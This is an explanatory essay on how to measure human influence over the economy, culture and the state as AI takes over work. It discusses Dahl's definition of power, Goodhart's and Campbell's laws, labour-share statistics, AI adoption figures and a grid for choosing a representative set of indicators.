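# Indicators of human influence over society, and what happens when governments act on them

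## What human influence over society is, and why people want to measure it

Human influence over society is the extent to which people's choices change what an economy, a culture or a state does. People exercise it when they vote, strike, choose what to buy, write songs or refuse orders. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) want to measure it because they expect AI systems to take over much of the work that gives people a say today. If AI did most of a country's work and drafted most of its laws, it would be hard to tell from common statistics whether citizens still influenced what the country did. Output per head would not show this, since a government can run a rich country without listening to anyone in it. Election turnout shows how many people vote, but not whether their votes change anything. Satisfaction surveys come closer, but people may be content and still have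 no say.

### Why AI might weaken human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument behind the worry, which is that people could lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. Economies, cultures and states have, on the whole, given people much of what they want. The paper attributes this partly to people's deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly to institutions' need for people. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive, and one that draws its army from them has reason not to enrage them. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper counts public schooling and wider political rights among the results. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand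 aside during a coup. Every society so far has depended on its people, so it is easy to overlook how much this dependence has protected them.

Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI could do the work more cheaply, employers would need people less, so people would have less money to spend and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

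Something similar could happen to governments. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income, can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive. The comparison is only suggestive, because Norway has plenty of oil and a responsive government. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025) lists Norway among the cases worth studying.

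Redistribution would not obviously restore people's influence. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people regain their spending power but depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The usual statistics would give little warning of this loss. Kulveit and colleagues think that GDP could grow fast, crime could fall and public services could improve while people had less and less say in all of it. They therefore want separate new measures for the economy, culture and politics, but admit that for many of these systems nobody has an outside reference point to measure against.

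Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback loops in this account all reduce human influence, and that the people in it are mostly passive. He expects people to resist, as they have before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, because the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe an outcome that is "global and permanent".

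The charge of passivity is somewhat overstated. *Gradual Disempowerment* devotes a whole section to regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes. But it presents these as things people ought to do, and Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would fight for them, or how. In the paper's defense, they do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and they answer that companies which profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion. Defenders could add, following the paper's argument, that past resistance worked, where it did, because companies and governments depended on people, and that AI would reduce this dependence. Screenwriters can strike because studios need scripts, and a crowd can topple a government when soldiers refuse to shoot.

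The disagreement is therefore largely about whether opposition forms early enough, while employers and governments still need the people who oppose them. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. His critique is strongest against the idea of a single, uniform slide, which is a reason to track countries separately. It is a much weaker argument against measuring at all because, if anything, people who might resist would want early figures more than people who never will.

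### What counts as influence

Most later discussion of power starts from the definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do ...". Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably in that essay. His definition requires A to change what B does. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them.

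Dahl turned this into a quantity. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, for that action and that response, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

In his example, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on national television and 0.1 if he does not, so *M* is 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, *M* is zero and A has no power over B in that matter.

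Suppose A is a country's citizens and B is its parliament, which passes 60% of the bills most citizens want and 60% of the bills most don't want. Citizens get the laws they want more often than not, but they have no influence on this measure because their wishes don't change a bill's chance of passing. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to influence, and a well-run country in which AI drafts the laws could look fine even if its citizens had no influence over them.

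Dahl added that A must act before B responds and that there must be some connection between them. He illustrated the first condition with a company president who announces every new policy and is obeyed at once. Somebody then discovers that the head of sales proposed each policy to him beforehand. A minister who signs whatever bills an AI system drafts would be in a similar position to that president.

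The formula is hard to use. *p*₂ describes what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. And each value of *M* applies to one action and one response, so any overall figure has to combine unlike things. Dahl compared his own ability to make ten students turn up for a Friday examination with the New Haven police's ability to stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought that any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary, because there is "no valid way" to combine the range of responses, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale.

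Later writers argued that observers who look only at decisions miss a good deal. In the 1960s Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed to control of the agenda, the power to keep a question from coming up for decision. If the AI system that drafts a country's bills never drafts one on rents, parliament's voting record contains no defeat for tenants. In the 1970s Steven Lukes added the shaping of preferences. A may get B to want what suits A, which leaves no conflict for anyone to see. Both can be made to fit Dahl's formula, since B still does what B would not otherwise have done, but they leave different evidence than open decisions do.

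Control of the agenda leaves some evidence, such as petitions that never reached a debate or complaints that no party took up. Shaped preferences are much harder to detect, because people ask for what they are given and sincerely say they wanted it. To calculate *M* here, one would have to know what the same people would have wanted under other conditions, which nobody can observe. Looking for preferences that nobody shaped doesn't help either. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture forms what everyone wants, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have baffled most people in most of history. A measure would therefore have to distinguish between kinds of shaping, such as teaching and advertising. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare, but that doesn't measure influence, since people can be very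 well looked after without having any say over their society.

### From a concept to figures

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, one of the two lead authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, published a list of research projects that he hoped others would take on. Measurement was the one he most wished he could do himself, "where I am making no effort to actually do it". Douglas broke it into these tasks:

- find out which features of the world are evidence of human influence or its loss;
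- work out how to measure or approximate them, in theory and in practice;
- forecast the values they might take in future;
- build a representative portfolio of them, and account for whatever is important but too hard to measure;
- fit the result to different groups, with particular thought for what is "legible" to governments;
- act on the information sensibly, without spoiling it in the process.

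Several of these words have technical meanings. Suppose a company wants its staff to be fit. Fitness is the *construct*, which the company wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Daily steps, resting pulse and the time it takes to climb four flights of stairs are *indicators*, observable quantities that serve as evidence about the construct. If the company sets everyone's insurance discount by steps alone, it is using steps as a *proxy*, an indicator that stands in for the construct in a decision. A *portfolio* is a set of indicators that together cover the construct and do not all fail in the same way. Steps, pulse and stair-climbing time make a better portfolio than steps and distance walked, which are both wrong if an employee leaves the phone that records them in a drawer.

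The company can print the three figures side by side as a *dashboard*, or scale, weight and add them into a fitness score out of 100, which is a *composite index*. If it then offers a bonus for 10,000 steps a day, the step count has a *target*, a value with a reward, penalty or legal duty attached. An employee might tie her phone to her dog to reach it. This is *gaming*, which means improving the indicator without improving the construct. The company could detect it with an *audit measure*, such as an occasional stair test with no bonus attached.

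The same thing can go wrong with human influence. Labour's share of GDP is a reasonable indicator of whether an economy still needs people. A government with a target for that share could pay a million citizens to do work that nobody needs, and the share would rise even though none of them had gained any influence.

Douglas's list includes the word "legible", which the political scientist James Scott made familiar in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Something is legible when it is simple and standardised enough for an official with no local knowledge to understand and act on. States have gone to great lengths to make their subjects legible, with fixed surnames, land registers and uniform weights and measures, because tax collectors cannot work from village custom. In Scott's best-known example, foresters in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began to describe woodland by the timber it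 would yield, and then planted new woodland to match the description, with one species of one age in straight rows. An official could assess such a forest from a table. The first trees grew well, but the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and the mixture of species that kept the soil healthy, neither of which the table recorded, and later plantings did badly as a result.

Something similar may hold for human influence. Ministers and courts can act on a simple standard figure, but they can do very little with an anthropologist's account of how a town makes decisions. Yet part of what ties a state to its people is informal, such as a clerk bending a rule for a family in trouble, and a standard form doesn't record it. Jedlička makes a related point from economic sociology, that indices sometimes help create the reality they are supposed to describe.

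Douglas warns that governments "might themselves be incentivised to reduce human influence in the long term". Officials who find citizens slow, costly or troublesome may want to depend on them less, and the same officials may choose the indicator, collect the data and publish the result. They may therefore have a motive to misreport human influence that they would rarely have for a measure such as rainfall. Douglas still thinks legible rules are needed. He expects red tape against disempowerment to fail in the long term but calls it "pretty crucial" in the short term, if someone can work out which barriers are both useful and feasible.

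### What happens once people act on a measure

In the 1970s, two people independently described a problem with the last task on the list, acting on the figures without spoiling them. One was Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money in order to control inflation. Each chose the definition of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and they tended to break down worst for the definition a bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*,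 printed in its 1976 conference volume.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reproduces what appears to be Goodhart's own account, describes his line as humorous and based on "some limited empirical observation", with no deeper analysis. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about examinations, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo record in *Goodhart's Law*. Her claim is more absolute than Goodhart's, which described a tendency and concerned a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without anybody cheating. Others have since sorted such failures into several variants. The account in the blog post also supports Douglas's warning, because it says that authorities often want to show that they have met the targets they set, and so may ignore it when they see the people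 they regulate manipulating the outcome.

The other was the American psychologist Donald Campbell. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and Dartmouth College published the paper in December 1976. In the reprint, Campbell (2011) states two "pessimistic laws". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that this use also makes the indicator more likely to distort the social processes it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's remark concerns a relationship that stops holding, while Campbell also warned that the thing being measured can get worse.

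Campbell's evidence was, as he said, "predominantly anecdotal", but the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote count. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on votes, while little had depended on the census until recently. Police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, made the rate misleading by leaving citizens' complaints unrecorded. They also undermined justice by giving burglars lighter sentences, through plea bargains, for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed. In Texarkana, firms that taught struggling pupils were paid according to gains in test scores, and they taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test.

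An outside evaluator exposed the Texarkana firms, and in a later experiment of the same kind the Seattle teachers' union did the monitoring. Campbell wanted researchers to study how such watchdogs uncover corruption, and to build their role into the way institutions measure things. Like many others, he also assumed that several imperfect indicators used together would work better than one. V. F. Ridgway, whose 1956 essay on performance measures Campbell cites, doubted this.

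## The 2025 list of indicators for the economy, culture and the state

When Douglas asked for a portfolio of indicators in May 2025, Kulveit and colleagues had already listed candidates in the part of *Gradual Disempowerment* on measurement. For the economy, they suggest labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content made by people, the depth of people's relationships with AI systems, and how persuasive those systems are. For the state, they suggest the complexity of legislation, the part AI plays in law and policy, and how well democratic mechanisms still work. The list gives no current values. Statistics offices have published labour's share of GDP for decades, but nobody has yet defined some of the other indicators well enough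 to measure them.

### The labour share

The labour share is the part of a country's income that people receive as pay for work. The formula is

labour share = (*C* + *S*) / *Y*

where *C* is what employers spend on their employees, including pension and insurance contributions, *S* is what the self-employed earn by their own labour, and *Y* is total income, usually GDP or the value added by businesses.

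*C* and *Y* come from the national accounts. *S* is harder to measure, because a plumber who owns her van and tools doesn't divide her earnings into a wage and a return on the van. Statisticians have to make that division, and *S* depends a good deal on how they do it. Suppose a country has an income of $1,000 billion a year. Its 10 million employees cost their employers $500 billion, or $50,000 each, and its 2 million self-employed people take home $120 billion in total.

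| Treatment of the self-employed | Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore their labour | 500 / 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Assume their businesses divide income as the rest of the economy does | 500 / (1,000 − 120) | 56.8% |
| Assume they earn the average employee's pay | (500 + 100) / 1,000 | 60.0% |
| Count everything they take home as pay for labour | (500 + 120) / 1,000 | 62.0% |

The range is 12 percentage points for the same country in the same year. The economist Douglas Gollin compared adjustments of this kind in *Getting Income Shares Right* (2002) and found that they removed much of the apparent gap between poor and rich countries, because poor countries have so many self-employed people.

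In January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share in the non-farm business sector at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The Bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. The non-farm business sector excludes government, farms, non-profit bodies and owner-occupied housing, so the figure is not comparable with the "around 60%" of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the global labour share fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed flat.

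AI alone does not explain the American record, because the labor share had been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots were on sale. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large firms, among other causes. Part of the fall also comes from how the share is measured. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the fall to the bureau's treatment of the self-employed.

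That treatment could distort the labour share in the other direction in future. Suppose a publisher dismisses a copywriter, who goes freelance and finds that AI has halved what clients will pay. The bureau would still count her as earning an average employee's hourly pay. If this happened to many people, the published labour share would not fully reflect the fall in their earnings.

Even a perfectly measured labour share can fall without people losing influence. A bakery might add $1 million of value a year, paying $800,000 in wages to its employees and $200,000 to an owner in another city. If the employees buy the bakery, cut their total wages to $600,000 and pay themselves the other $400,000 as dividends, the labour share falls from 80% to 60%, but they gain control over what they bake, when they work and whom they hire.

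The labour share can also hold steady while people lose influence. For example, a company might replace 100 programmers paid $60,000 each with 10 specialists paid $600,000 each to direct AI systems. It would still spend $6 million on labour, but 90 fewer people would have work they could withhold. This change would show in the number of people employed, or in the gap between average and median pay, so at least one of these should be reported alongside the labour share.

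### What AI earns, decides and spends

The national accounts don't record AI's share of GDP, which would seem the natural counterpart. They divide income between workers, owners and the government, and count what AI earns as owners' income, along with the profits from buildings and lorries. Adding up the revenue of AI companies instead could understate AI's role, because AI may do a great deal of work for very little money. Suppose an insurer pays 100 claims clerks $6 million a year and replaces them with an AI service that costs $500,000. The service does all the clerks' work for a twelfth of their pay. If a rival then offers the same service at half the price, AI's share of GDP measured this way falls, even though AI is doing the same amount of work.

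Nobody counts the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes either. A statistician would first have to define what counts as one decision, and then determine who made it. If a board approves a factory closure that an AI system recommended, the minutes record a decision by the board. The board is then like Dahl's company president, who announced policies that the head of sales had already chosen. The closest existing figure is the R&D Automation Index from the AI company Anthropic, which covers one kind of work at one company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

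Unsupervised spending should be easier to count, because every payment leaves a record. Banks and card networks could in principle mark the payments that an AI agent starts and no person approves, but they publish no such series. A total would also be an imperfect measure of human control. It would include the groceries bought by an agent that a woman told to keep her fridge full for under $100 a week, even if she got exactly what she asked for, and it would leave out 300 invoices that a finance officer approved in one morning with little time to check each one.

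### Content, companionship and persuasion

For culture, the phrase "widely consumed" is important because AI's share of the songs released can be much larger than its share of listening. In November 2025 the music streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving about 50,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of everything delivered to it. Those tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged that much of this was fraud, with machines playing the songs to collect royalties. The figures depend on Deezer's own detection software and cover only songs that AI made entirely, so a song with a chorus written by a chatbot but sung by a person counts as human.

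Authorship is also only part of cultural influence. If people wrote every song on a service but an AI system chose what each listener heard, the indicator would be 100% even though the system shaped what became popular, and perhaps what musicians wrote.

Evidence about relationships between people and AI systems comes mainly from surveys. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found in 2025 that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about half used one at least a few times a month. These figures show how common such relationships are, but Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how deep they go. Counts of regular users don't distinguish a teenager who asks a chatbot for jokes from one who consults it before every quarrel with her parents.

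Persuasion has better data, because researchers can run experiments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence of what AI systems can do, but it doesn't show how often anyone uses them this way, or on whose behalf. If a tenants' association used a persuasive AI system to win an argument with the city council that it would otherwise have lost, its members would gain influence.

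### Laws, officials and elections

Kulveit and colleagues include the complexity of legislation because citizens and their representatives can hardly influence laws they cannot understand. Researchers have long measured this complexity. Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito (2014), for instance, scored the parts of the United States Code by their structure, their language and how often they refer to one another. But governments publish no standard annual figure, and complexity is only loosely related to human influence. Most people could not understand tax law well before AI, and a chatbot that explains it might help them. A one-page law that hands all decisions on housing benefit to an automated system would score as simple, even though it takes those decisions away from people.

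Governments publish some information about their own use of AI. American federal agencies list their uses in an annual inventory, which had more than 1,700 entries for 2024. Such a list counts a tool that sorts emails the same as one that helps decide who gets a pension. It also leaves out the military and the intelligence services, whose dependence on people, Kulveit and colleagues argue, protects citizens from their rulers. Publicity is no guide to a use's importance either. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister made an AI system called Diella the minister responsible for public procurement, and the appointment was reported worldwide. A ministry whose lawyers quietly let AI draft every bill would attract much less attention.

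The last item, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms, comes closest to the construct. The best-known attempt to measure it resembles Dahl's formula. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) took 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 on which pollsters had asked the public's opinion, and checked whether the government adopted each one. After allowing for the wishes of affluent people and organised interest groups, they found that support from average citizens hardly raised the chance of adoption.

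Critics pointed out that average and affluent Americans wanted the same thing on about 90% of these questions, which leaves few cases that could show whose wishes counted. Likewise, if citizens and the AI systems that advise their government nearly always agree, researchers would need to study a very large number of decisions to tell which of them the government is following. Gilens and Page's data also took years to collect and were twelve years old by the time the study was published. Organisations that rate democracies produce yearly figures, which are quicker but depend more on judgement.

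| Indicator | What it measures | Data and producer | Recent value | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Pay for work as a share of income | Yes: statistics offices | 53.8%, US non-farm business, third quarter of 2025 | Falls when workers become owners; holds when a few people earn far more |
| AI share of GDP | Income from work that AI does | No agreed definition | None | Stays small if AI is cheap |
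| Corporate decisions made by AI | Who decides in large firms | No: only company reports on narrower work | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 | A formal sign-off counts as a human decision |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Payments no person approved | No public series | None | Includes purchases the buyer wanted |
| Human-made content | Who makes what people read, watch and hear | Partial: platforms | AI tracks are 34% of deliveries to Deezer and about 0.5% of plays, November 2025 | Ignores who selects the content |
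| Human-AI relationships | How common and how deep they are | Partial: surveys | 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion, 2025 | Counts users, with little on depth |
| AI's persuasive ability | Power to change minds in experiments | Yes: researchers | Nearly three times the effect of professional canvassers on donations, June 2026 | A capability, whoever uses it |
| Complexity of legislation | How hard laws are to follow | Occasional academic studies | No standard figure | A simple law can delegate everything |
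| AI's role in law and policy | Where governments use AI | Partial: government inventories | More than 1,700 uses in US agencies, 2024 round | Trivial and serious uses count alike |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Whether citizens' wishes change policy | Occasional academic studies | None for 2025 or 2026 on Gilens and Page's method | Agreement between groups hides whose wishes counted |

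### Using AI is not the same as losing influence

Several of the indicators measure how much people use AI, which is the easiest kind of data to find. In the United States, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post from January 2026, objects that many proposed measures fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone had AI write all their code, they would not necessarily lose any influence that matters, and many would be glad of the help. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell augmentation from displacement among the questions that still need research.

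The objection is very strong against the figures technology companies publish about their own code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. By February 2026, Google's parent company put the share at about half. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

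One engineer at such a company might ask an AI system for a faster search page, read and reject the first version, explain why and accept the second. Another, late for a deadline, might accept forty changes without opening them. AI wrote all the code in both cases, so both count the same way toward the company's percentage. By Dahl's measure, only the first engineer had influence, because the objection changed the product and the second engineer's presence made no difference. The share of AI-written code could therefore rise from 25% to 80% while engineers lose none of their influence or nearly all of it.

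Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a better attempt, because leading a piece of work involves more decisions than typing it out. Its rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is also hard to dismiss as a change in typing habits. But the 26% refers to work that Claude leads under human supervision, and supervisors can have a good deal of influence over that work if they often send Claude back to try something else, or very little if they approve whatever arrives. Measuring their influence would require knowing how often they overrule Claude and whether the research then goes differently. Another problem, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it made the ratings with its own models. An outside group could check a sample of them by hand.

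Adoption figures are still useful despite this objection. A tax office that uses no AI has not handed any of its decisions to AI, so a low figure is fairly reassuring, even though a high one proves little. High adoption can also be a reason to worry, even where every worker is delighted with the AI, because it makes employers less dependent on those workers. If Google's engineers had walked out in 2015, the writing of new code would have stopped, but if they walked out once AI could write and test nearly all of it, work might continue for a week without noticeable disruption. The engineers would have lost some of their leverage as a group, even though each of them could do more than before.

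Researchers who study women's empowerment in poor countries know this pattern well. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, point out that the power of individuals and of their group can change independently, or even in opposite directions. If a policy reserves 1% of civil service jobs for local women, for example, every woman can compete for a post, but women as a group gain hardly any access to government. Similarly, a survey that asked each engineer whether AI had made them more capable would miss the engineers' loss of leverage as a group. A better question would be how long the company could carry on without all of them.

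### Better evidence than adoption

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes keeping the adoption figures and also collecting other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. An interviewer could ask an engineer when they last rejected a change and what happened afterwards. Interviews are slow and don't produce a percentage, but a few dozen might be enough to show whether "reviewed and accepted by engineers" means much at a particular company.

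Researchers can also ask people whether they feel they have lost influence. Asking is cheap and often sensible, since a benefits officer usually knows whether her manager lets her overrule the software. It is much less reliable for culture, because people whose preferences have been shaped may not notice a loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on governing AI's effects on culture, calls such losses "self-concealing" and argues that consumer boycotts and elections are therefore not enough to correct them.

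Evidence of such concealment also comes from places where AI plays no part. Gram and colleagues cite an ethnography of a fishing village in southern India where women often regarded domestic violence as a force of nature that broke out when men lost their temper. A questionnaire asking these women whether anyone was restricting them might have found few problems.

Still, *Memetic Capture* separates culture too sharply from the other systems when it claims that people can in principle recognise economic and political losses but not cultural ones. A voter may never find out that AI kept a question off the agenda, and plenty of people complain about AI-generated music. Another problem is that if contentment counts as a symptom of lost influence, no survey can show that people still have influence. It seems safer to treat self-reports about culture as weak evidence in both directions and to look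 for other evidence to compare them with.

The post's most original suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. It compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result, which is more like curating. A commenter adds the example of musical instruments. A program that edits sound waves directly can produce any sound, while a piano can produce relatively few, but a pianist can compose with a piano because she knows what each key will do.

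To test whether loan officers understand their bank's AI system, researchers could show each officer 50 past applications and ask which ones the system rejected. If the system accepted 40 of them, an officer who answered "accepted" every time would get 40 right, so only scores above 40 would show any understanding. Researchers could repeat the test each year, and falling scores would be a warning that the officers no longer understood a system they were supposed to direct.

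The weakness of such a test is that people can predict a system without controlling it, as a prisoner can predict exactly when the guard will lock the door. People also sometimes control a system they cannot predict, as when a chess player asks a computer for a move she would never have found and decides not to play it. A high score therefore shows that people could steer the system sensibly if they were allowed to, but separate evidence is needed to show that they are allowed to.

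The post also considers formal definitions of power from research on AI agents. One defines an agent's power as how well it could do, on average across many different goals, if it acted in the best possible way. This is close to the everyday idea of having options, but it assumes that the agent knows how to use them. The post's counterexample is a person who has a remote control for the universe but no idea what the buttons do, and so isn't particularly powerful. The post's last suggestion is to send human reviewers cases they ought to reject and see whether they do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for lost influence on a smaller scale, inside single conversations with an AI assistant.

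### Choosing a representative set

A set of ten indicators can still have gaps if several of them measure nearly the same thing. One way to find the gaps is to draw a grid of what the set should cover and see which cells are empty. *Measuring Empowerment in Practice* (Alsop and Heinsohn, 2005), a World Bank working paper, offers a good model from development economics. It defines empowerment as the capacity to turn choices into the actions and outcomes one wants, and measures it directly by asking whether a person has a choice, whether she uses it, and whether it brings the result she wanted.

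Their example is a woman in Benin who wanted to send her daughters to school. The three questions are whether there was a school they could go to, whether she decided to send them, and whether they attended. No law kept girls out of school, but her husband thought educating them was a poor investment and the school's staff thought girls' education was a waste of time. A researcher who looked only at the law would have concluded that she was free to choose. Attendance figures alone would not have shown whether the girls stayed at home because of the school, their mother or their father.

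Alsop and Heinsohn ask these questions separately for the state, the market and society, because a person may have a say in one and none in another. They also distinguish between local, intermediate and national levels. Some rural communities in Mexico, for instance, are well organised locally but powerless beyond the village.

Their scheme needs two changes to fit human influence. Culture has to replace "society", which in their paper means family and community, and the last of their three questions has to be stricter. For women's political power, the three questions are whether elections take place, whether women try to vote and whether they succeed in voting. By that last standard, a woman has achieved her choice once she has voted, even if the government ignores the result. For human influence, a choice takes effect only when it changes what the economy, the culture or the state does.

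With these changes, six of the ten indicators find a place:

| | People have a choice | They use it | It takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | *empty* | Corporate decisions made by AI; unsupervised AI spending | *empty* |
| Culture | *empty* | Human-made content | *empty* |
| State | Complexity of legislation | AI's role in law and policy | Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms |

Some of these placements are debatable. Complexity of legislation, for example, belongs under "having a choice" only in the sense that people can't really choose between laws they don't understand. The other four indicators describe conditions that make influence easier or harder to exercise. The labour share is what Alsop and Heinsohn would call an asset, something that helps people make choices but isn't itself a choice. Persuasive AI and close relationships with AI systems affect how people form their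 wishes, and AI's share of GDP describes how much AI does.

The grid shows that only one indicator on the list addresses whether people's choices take effect, and it covers only the state. This question matters most on Dahl's definition. Researchers could fill some of the gaps. For the economy, they could record whether companies change their plans after strikes or boycotts. For culture, they could ask a platform to show whether the songs that listeners skip become rarer. To find out whether workers have a choice, they could estimate how many could find a comparable job within three months.

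A guide from J-PAL, a network of economists who run experiments on poverty programmes, mentions several ways to collect such evidence: asking people about past decisions, observing a real choice, and treating some outcomes as a proxy for the ability to choose. Observing a real choice is probably the most convincing where practical. For example, a company could let staff switch off an AI system for a week without giving a reason, and see whether anyone does.

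Cells that nobody can fill should stay in the published table, marked as empty. Alsop and Heinsohn do not require data for every cell, and the projects they describe left many out on purpose. An education project in Honduras ignored the market. That is fine for evaluating schools, but in a national portfolio, a minister who sees five good figures and no gaps will assume that things are going well, when the problems may be in the cells that nobody measured.

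Even if researchers filled every cell, they could still disagree about what belongs there. Gram and colleagues describe a dispute about whether a person must act for herself to be empowered or whether others may act on her behalf. AI agents make this dispute practical. If a man lets an agent do his shopping, choose his insurance and write to his member of parliament, and he likes the results, it is unclear whether he has gained influence or given it away. He would appear to have lost influence if researchers measured unsupervised spending, but to have gained it if they surveyed his satisfaction. Gram and colleagues advise researchers to state their assumptions, choose one main measure, and use the rival measures to check how far the conclusion depends on that choice.

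### Why twelve indicators may be worth two

A portfolio can also have every cell filled and still contain much less information than its length suggests, because the indicators may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose there are *n* indicators of the same thing, each equal to the true value plus an error. All the errors have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The variance of the average is then

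(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *m* indicators whose errors were unrelated, the variance of the average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent indicators that would be as accurate as the actual set:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twelve indicators with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never reach 2 when *r* is 0.5. Four indicators with a correlation of 0.1 have an effective number of about 3.1. It is therefore usually better to look for one new indicator with a different source of error than for five more of the same kind.

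The correlation in the formula is between the indicators' errors. Two good indicators of human influence should rise and fall together because they measure the same thing, so it would be a mistake to drop one for that reason. The effective number of indicators falls when they share a cause of error, such as the same company supplying both figures. Google and Anthropic both sell AI for writing code, and neither company's figure for the share of its code written by AI separates careful review from a quick click. A third company's figure would add little, whereas interviews with engineers at either company would add a lot.

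Nobody can calculate *r* for human influence, since that would require knowing the true level of influence. One has to estimate it from who collects the figures, from whom, by what definition and with what interest in the result. The formula also assumes that all the indicators are equally accurate and measure the same thing, which is not true of song downloads and tax laws. And it covers only errors that vary. If every indicator in a set wrongly counted the use of AI as lost influence, they could all be wrong by the same amount, and averaging them would not help. So the formula is best used as a rough guide when deciding which indicators to add.

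### Attempts so far

Nobody appears to have built a portfolio of indicators that covers all three systems. The economy has received the most attention. *The Agentic Economy* (May 2026) compiles public figures on AI investment, firms' adoption of AI, robots, electricity used by computing, and workers' moves between jobs. It uses only simple calculations that a reader can repeat, such as growth rates and measures of concentration, and does not estimate AI's effects on employment or inequality. Its aim is to show that software and machines are taking over part of what people used to do in the economy. This is useful groundwork, but it is evidence about activity, and the adoption objection applies to nearly all of it.

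*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, is more directly about gradual disempowerment. It is a dashboard with space for a few key indicators and a feed of recent news, and its stated aim is to follow AI's growing influence over economic, cultural and social systems. Because it sets out to measure AI's influence, readers must infer what has happened to human influence. That inference is safe only if people always lose influence when AI gains it, but both can gain, as with the tenants' association and its persuasive AI system.

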